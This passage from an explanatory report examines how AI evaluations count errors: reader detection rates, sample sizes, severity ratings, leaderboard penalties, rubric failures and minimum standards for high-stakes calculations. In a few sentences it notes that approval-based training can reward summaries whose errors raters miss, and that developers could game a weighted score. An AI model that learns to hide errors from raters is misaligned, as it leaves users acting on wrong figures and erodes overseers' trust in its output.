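| Annotators from a public translation competition | 12.3% | 26.6% |

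The competition annotators followed different instructions and typically spent about a minute on a passage, compared with 14 minutes for the linguists, so their low figure may be weak evidence of their ability. Everyone in the table was looking for errors, so people reading normally would probably notice fewer.

The linguists marked less than half of the errors that their colleagues had marked. Some of this gap is real disagreement about what counts as an error, since translation is partly a matter of taste. Seeded formula errors avoid most of this problem because the researchers know the right answer.

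### How many judgments are enough?

The number of judgments depends on the detection rate and on how precise the estimate needs to be:

number of judgments = 1.96² × rate × (1 − rate) ÷ margin²

The 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. For a detection rate of 15% and a margin of 5 percentage points, the formula gives 1.96² × 0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 0.05², or about 196 judgments for each type of error. For a rate near 50%, the number rises to about 385.

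These judgments must be independent. If each person judges four wrong answers, a careful reader may catch all four and a trusting reader none. Four judgments from one person therefore contain less information than one judgment from each of four people. With a moderate correlation of 0.2 between one person's judgments, the study would need about 314 judgments from 79 people. The study should also use many different summaries, because one unusually obvious error could distort the rate.

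Natural reading is expensive to study because most of the summaries should be correct. If each type of error appears in 5% of summaries, researchers need about 3,920 readings to get 196 judgments of each type. Including errors more often would save money, but people seem to catch a larger share of errors when errors are common, so the measured detection rate might be too high.

A smaller study may be enough to choose between two models. Suppose readers catch 6 of 40 formula errors. The true rate is then probably between 6% and 30%, well below the 60% at which models A and B tie if the 80% rate for invented facts is right. A study would need about 250 judgments of each error type to have an 80% chance of finding a difference between detection rates of 15% and 25%.

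### How people and models rate severity

Some financial errors don't need a severity rating because researchers can calculate their size in dollars. One example is the gap between simple and compound interest on the $5,000 debt. A gap twice as large is twice the error, though the borrower's actual loss depends on what they do with the wrong figure.

For other errors, researchers usually ask people or language models for ratings. Popov and colleagues used a five-point scale from trivial to critical and found that both professional linguists and models often underrated major errors. Of the errors that a colleague had rated 4 or 5, the linguists marked 65.3% but rated only 54.0% at 3 or higher. They therefore gave a rating of 1 or 2 to about one in six of the major errors they marked.

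In *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 25 university students and four models to rate descriptions of pictures from 0 to 100. Each description contained one planted error in a person's age, gender, clothing type or clothing color. Participants compared it with either the picture or a correct description.

The models' ratings correlated with the students' ratings at about 0.5 to 0.8, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This level of agreement is useful, but it can hide differences between types of error. The students gave the lowest ratings to gender errors, followed by color, age and clothing type. Only one model, Doubao, ranked the types in essentially the same order. The others were more lenient about color errors than the students were.

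People don't always agree on severity either. In an earlier experiment by van Miltenburg and colleagues, participants considered color errors the most severe, ahead of gender errors. The two experiments had different participants and procedures, so one group's severity ranking may not apply to another. Neither experiment measured how much harm an error would do if someone acted on it.

Sun and colleagues also didn't tell participants that the descriptions contained errors, so a high rating could mean that a participant thought the error was minor or didn't notice it. If researchers used such ratings for severity in the undetected harm formula, errors that are hard to detect would look less harmful than they are. To avoid this, severity raters should see the error marked, with the correct answer beside it and an explanation of what could happen if a reader acts on the wrong answer.

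## Should evaluations give more weight to errors that are hard to detect?

Developers should give extra weight to hard-to-detect errors when they choose what to fix, because even rough estimates of how often readers notice each kind of error can help them find errors that users will never report. A weighted score is less useful for ranking models, since the ranking can depend on who the readers are. A minimum standard for high-stakes calculations, such as drug doses, works better for deciding whether to release a model, because good answers elsewhere can't make up for a wrong dose.

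### How evaluations score errors now

An accuracy score counts every wrong answer equally. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%.

The same test has a Net Score, which subtracts a point for each wrong answer but not for a refusal to answer. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, while Claude Fable 5.1 gets 46. The published figures imply that Claude got about 22% of the questions wrong, and that Gemini got about 59% right and only 5% wrong. Claude therefore scores higher than Gemini if wrong answers are not penalized, but lower if each one cancels out a correct answer. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, defends the penalty by arguing that many evaluations reward guessing.

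*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* reports an experiment in which GPT-5 answered 4,326 factual questions, then tried them again with a safeguard that made it decline whenever two of its answers disagreed. The safeguard cut its wrong answers from 44% to 14%, but it also cut accuracy from 49% to 42%. A leaderboard based on accuracy would therefore rank the version without the safeguard higher, even though it gave about three times as many wrong answers.

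The paper proposes telling the model the penalty for an error. If a right answer gains one point and a wrong one loses three, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* also recommends penalizing confident errors more than uncertainty. But these penalties don't depend on whether a reader would notice the error, so a fake citation and a wrong interest formula lose the same number of points. They also do little to prevent errors in formulas when the model is fully confident, because it will still answer.

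Other evaluations weight errors by severity. NashNova Research's *AgenticFinBench* (2026) scores AI agents on 230 real financial requests. It deducts 3 points out of 100 for a minor error, 12 for a major one and 25 for a critical one. A critical error also caps the total at 60. Breaking a key calculation counts as a critical error, so an answer that would otherwise score 95 drops to 60.

These levels describe how much an error damages the answer, not how likely a reader is to notice it. An answer would probably lose 25 points for the simple-interest mistake whether it showed the working or only the total. The benchmark separately reports a hallucination rate, which might not count the mistake. If the agent's records contain the right balance and rate, a total calculated from them may count as supported even though the formula is wrong.

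Some studies measure whether people notice errors, but they report the result alongside the score instead of using it to weight the errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewing an AI system's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly rejected 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. If harm is proportional to an error's size, a missed four-point error does twice as much harm as a missed two-point error. But because the experts caught four-point errors more often, the average undetected harm per error is only about 27% higher.

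Huang (2026), in *SPRING-5*, studied AI agents that used software tools with faulty instructions. In 54% of the wrong answers, no rejected request, refusal or repeated attempt signaled the error. The main score penalizes all wrong answers equally, so Huang reports these silent failures separately. They give monitoring software no signal, but a person might still notice some of them.

### The case for weighting

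Readers usually lose a few minutes to an error they catch, but an error they miss can do its full harm. If an evaluation counts both equally, it gives developers no reason to fix the missed ones first.

Suppose readers miss 20% of invented facts and 85% of formula errors, as in the earlier two-model example, and a developer has time to remove either 20 invented facts or 15 formula errors. Removing the formula errors would prevent about 13 undetected errors. Removing the invented facts would prevent only 4, though it would improve accuracy more.

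User complaints also draw attention to errors that people notice. *FailureAtlas* (2026) divides failures in the software that runs language models into loud ones, such as crashes, and silent ones that pass every standard check. It argues that silent failures are underrepresented in bug reports because nothing flags them, not because they are rare. Formula errors in AI summaries are probably underreported for the same reason. Training on human approval can make this worse by rewarding summaries whose errors raters miss.

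A score could counteract this because developers in effect optimize for scores throughout a model's development, as *Evaluating large language models* points out. The paper argues for penalizing wrong guesses, not for weighting errors by how hard they are to detect. Extending its argument to detection is reasonable but raises several problems.

### Objections to a weighted score

Detection rates depend on the reader, the interface and the date. A loan officer may catch an error that a first-time borrower misses, and a redesigned search page could change how often either of them catches errors.

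Accuracy has a similar weakness, since it depends on which questions are tested. In both cases, evaluators can state the conditions and check whether changing them changes the result. In the two-model example, the ranking stays the same as long as readers catch fewer than 60% of formula errors. The statistics learners caught 15%, and the rate in spreadsheet research was roughly 50%, so both are below that threshold. If the ranking differs between groups of readers, each group needs its own, because an average could mislead all of them.

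A single score can also hide value judgments. Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* lists the weights behind Artificial Analysis' overall score, in which accuracy on the knowledge test counts for 10% and avoiding hallucinations counts for 5%. Someone who cares more about avoiding false answers might reverse those weights and get a different ranking.

Counting all errors equally also involves a value judgment, because it treats a wrong middle name and a doubled dose as equally bad. Publishing the weights and the error counts would let people recalculate the score with their own weights. This only partly answers the objection, since many people will look only at the ranking.

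Developers might try to improve the score by making errors easier to notice instead of rarer. If a warning on every calculation raised the share of formula errors that readers catch from 15% to 50%, undetected errors would fall by 41% even though the model made just as many errors. Some of that improvement would be real, because fewer people would act on a wrong figure. But the warning might also make readers reject correct answers, so the score needs to count those rejections too.

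Using a fixed weight for each type of error would remove the benefit of such a warning, but a developer could then raise the score by replacing formula errors with the same number of invented facts. Publishing the unweighted accuracy score alongside the weighted one would expose both tricks, since neither makes the model more accurate.

Errors that readers notice can also reduce their trust. In a pilot survey, Martindale and Carpuat (*Fluency Over Adequacy*, 2018) found that people reacted strongly to awkward machine translations but were much less concerned about fluent, inaccurate ones. A score that counts only missed errors would barely penalize the awkward translations.

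The solution is to count the harm from caught errors separately, starting with the time readers spend checking. For a small error, such as the $2 gap on a two-month debt, that time can be worth more than the amount of the error. Lost trust is harder to measure, and some of it is useful, since the statistics learners who trusted the chatbot less were better at reporting its errors.

Severity ratings may already reflect how hard an error is to detect. *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) rates errors from 0 to 4, partly by their effect on a reader. An error rated 0.5 would not mislead a careful reader, while one rated 2.5 would clearly mislead someone who acted on the answer.

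Multiplying a severity rating by the share of readers who miss the error can count detection twice. Suppose two errors each cost $100 when missed, but all readers miss the first and only a quarter miss the second. The second error does a quarter as much undetected harm. If a rater has already lowered the second error's rating from 100 to 25 because it is easy to notice, multiplying by a quarter again gives 6.25, which makes it look one-sixteenth as bad as the first. Raters can avoid this by assuming that the reader misses the error and judging only what happens next.

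Few detection rates have been measured, so many weights would be guesses, as they often are in failure mode and effects analysis. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) uses hand-set weights to score risky language, such as advice to change a dose, in medical answers. It describes the weights as relative severity, not calibrated estimates of harm, and says the score is for comparing models rather than deciding whether to deploy one.

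However, equal weights are also a guess. If readers miss 85% of formula errors and 20% of invented facts, a formula error should count about four times as much as an invented fact. Counting it two or three times as much would be closer than equal weights, but counting it 20 times as much would be further off, as would giving invented facts the higher weight. Guessed weights are therefore worth using only when there is good evidence about which errors are harder to catch, and they should stay modest.

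None of these weights can help if the grader misses the error. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) planted single errors in AI answers to medical questions, then graded the original and altered answers with the same rubric, a list of criteria written in advance. One altered answer gave a dose 100 times too high and got essentially the same score as the original. Clinicians judged in about 80% of their reviews that the planted errors would change a patient's diagnosis or treatment.

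Rubrics worked better when they listed specific facts to check. In a separate test with errors that were hard to detect, removing those criteria raised the share of ties between right and wrong answers from 3.6% to 39%. For calculations, this suggests the rubric should include the correct formula, because without it the score may not reflect the errors that deserve the most weight.

### Alternatives to a weighted score

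Four other methods avoid combining frequency, detection and severity into one number. Each shows something that a weighted score hides but loses something else.

| Method | What it shows that a weighted score hides | What a weighted score shows that it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Separate error rates by type | Which errors a model makes | Which model leaves more undetected harm overall |
| Severity distribution | Whether a model makes many small errors or a few large ones | Whether readers would catch the large ones |
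| Minimum standard | Whether a model fails at a critical task, however well it does elsewhere | Differences between models that all pass |
| Tests of readers' decisions | Whether an error changes what people do | How much each type of error contributes |

Reporting a separate rate for each kind of error helps developers find specific weaknesses. *InvestPhilBench* (2026) tests how well models apply expert investors' methods and reports six kinds of failure. Its software flagged 61% and 85% of answers from two cheaper Gemini models for leaving out a "kill criterion", a condition for abandoning an investment. Two stronger models had rates below 27% for every kind of failure.

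The rates are only as accurate as the software or people that sort the errors. For one of the six failures, the benchmark's software found only 22% of the cases. In the translation study by Popov and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.2 overcounted, marking about six times as many major errors as the expert linguists did.

#### The severity distribution in ERRORQUAKE

Wang gave 21 open-weight models 10,000 factual questions. Language models then rated each answer's severity on the scale from 0 to 4. To describe how quickly errors become rarer as they get worse, Wang borrowed a formula from the study of earthquakes:

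log₁₀ N = a − b × m

N is the number of errors with a severity of at least m, and a depends on the total number of errors. The slope, b, is the main result. Errors become ten times rarer with each extra point of severity if b is 1, but only about three times rarer if b is 0.5, so a lower b means a larger share of errors are severe.

Wang reports that, of the 210 possible pairs among the 21 models, 85 had similar error rates but clearly different slopes with human ratings, compared with 31 with ratings from language models. The paper describes human raters for only 519 answers, about 35 from each of 15 models, so the basis for the 85 is unclear and 31 is the safer figure.

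Wang's main example is also weaker than it looks. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B were both wrong about 58.6% of the time, and the paper's counts show that each made about 4,260 errors rated 3 or higher per million questions. Their slopes, 0.66 for DeepSeek and 1.12 for Ministral, suggest that DeepSeek makes more severe errors, but they describe different parts of the scale. In the full results, Wang fitted DeepSeek's slope to all its errors but Ministral's only to those rated 2.5 or higher.

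The raw counts are better evidence. Mistral Medium 3 and Qwen3-Next-80B both had error rates of about 59%, but Mistral made about 7,600 errors rated 3 or higher per million questions and Qwen made about 3,300, a difference that accuracy alone would not show.

These counts still depend on the language models' ratings, which are often too harsh. A human expert checked 340 answers rated 2 and considered a third of the ratings too high. One common mistake was to rate a correct but rounded number as a moderate error. This mistake would be a serious problem in a test of calculations.

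The scale also ranks some errors in nearly the opposite order to the one a score based on undetected harm would give. An answer built on a wrong central claim gets a 3, while one that invents a book or a court case gets a 4. A reader can search for the book, but a wrong interest formula would probably get a lower rating and be harder to catch. Wang wants people to use the benchmark as a diagnostic tool rather than a leaderboard, which seems right given these problems.

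#### Minimum standards and decision tests

A minimum standard keeps good answers from making up for a dangerous one. Artificial Analysis applies such a standard in its version of Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, where work that meets every other criterion gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination. A similar rule for AI summaries could fail any model that gets more than one in 1,000 dose calculations wrong.

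Such a rule may be necessary because a model with a higher average score can still give as many dangerous answers. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Development of a Framework for Evaluating Large Language Model Safety and Reliability*, had two emergency physicians score six models' answers to 54 difficult medical cases. GPT-5.1 averaged 12.9 out of 15 and DeepSeek V3.1 averaged 11.5, but GPT-5.1 gave 12 dangerous recommendations in 162 answers and DeepSeek V3.1 gave 11.

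The main drawback is the number of tests required. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 answers is wrong, a model must answer about 3,000 questions without an error. Even the safest model in the emergency study, DeepSeek R1, gave 2 dangerous answers out of 162, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 4.4%. Each question also needs repeating, because in 31 of the 34 combinations of model and case that produced a dangerous answer, the model gave a safe answer on at least one other attempt.

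Tests of readers' decisions come closest to measuring real harm, because a missed error doesn't always change what someone does. Suppose a borrower uses a chatbot to compare two $5,000 loans at 24% and 30%. If the chatbot wrongly applies simple interest to both, both totals will be too low, but the 24% loan will still look cheaper, so a borrower who misses the error will make the right choice anyway.

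In the teaching-video study, experts often recognized a bad AI rating but rarely changed their own ratings afterward. Detection alone therefore doesn't show whether an error affected the final decision. A decision test measures that effect, but it needs many participants for each task and may have to be repeated when the model changes.

### Ranking models, releasing them and fixing them

The most useful result for ranking chatbots would be a table of accuracy and error rates by type, with detection rates for a stated group of readers. A weighted score can accompany the table if the ranking stays the same across a reasonable range of detection rates. If the ranking changes within that range, no single ranking is reliable enough to guide someone choosing a chatbot for loan questions.

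For a release decision, the developer has to judge whether the model is safe enough, not whether it is better than another one. A model can have the lowest undetected harm of any on the market and still get too many doses wrong. The developer should start with minimum standards for the most dangerous calculations, then run decision tests with the people who will use the model.

Even then, passing a test is limited evidence of safety. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) examined 26 popular benchmarks and found that each carried a significant risk of misleading people in at least one way, such as through poor coverage or unclear results.

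Weighting is most useful for deciding which errors to fix first, which is also how engineers use failure mode and effects analysis. The weights can be less precise here because the developer only needs to get the order right. If a developer must choose between removing 20 invented facts and 15 formula errors, and both kinds do equal harm and take equal effort to fix, the formula errors should come first unless readers catch more than about 73% of them. A developer can make that judgment with a small study of its own users, before anyone agrees on weights for a public leaderboard.
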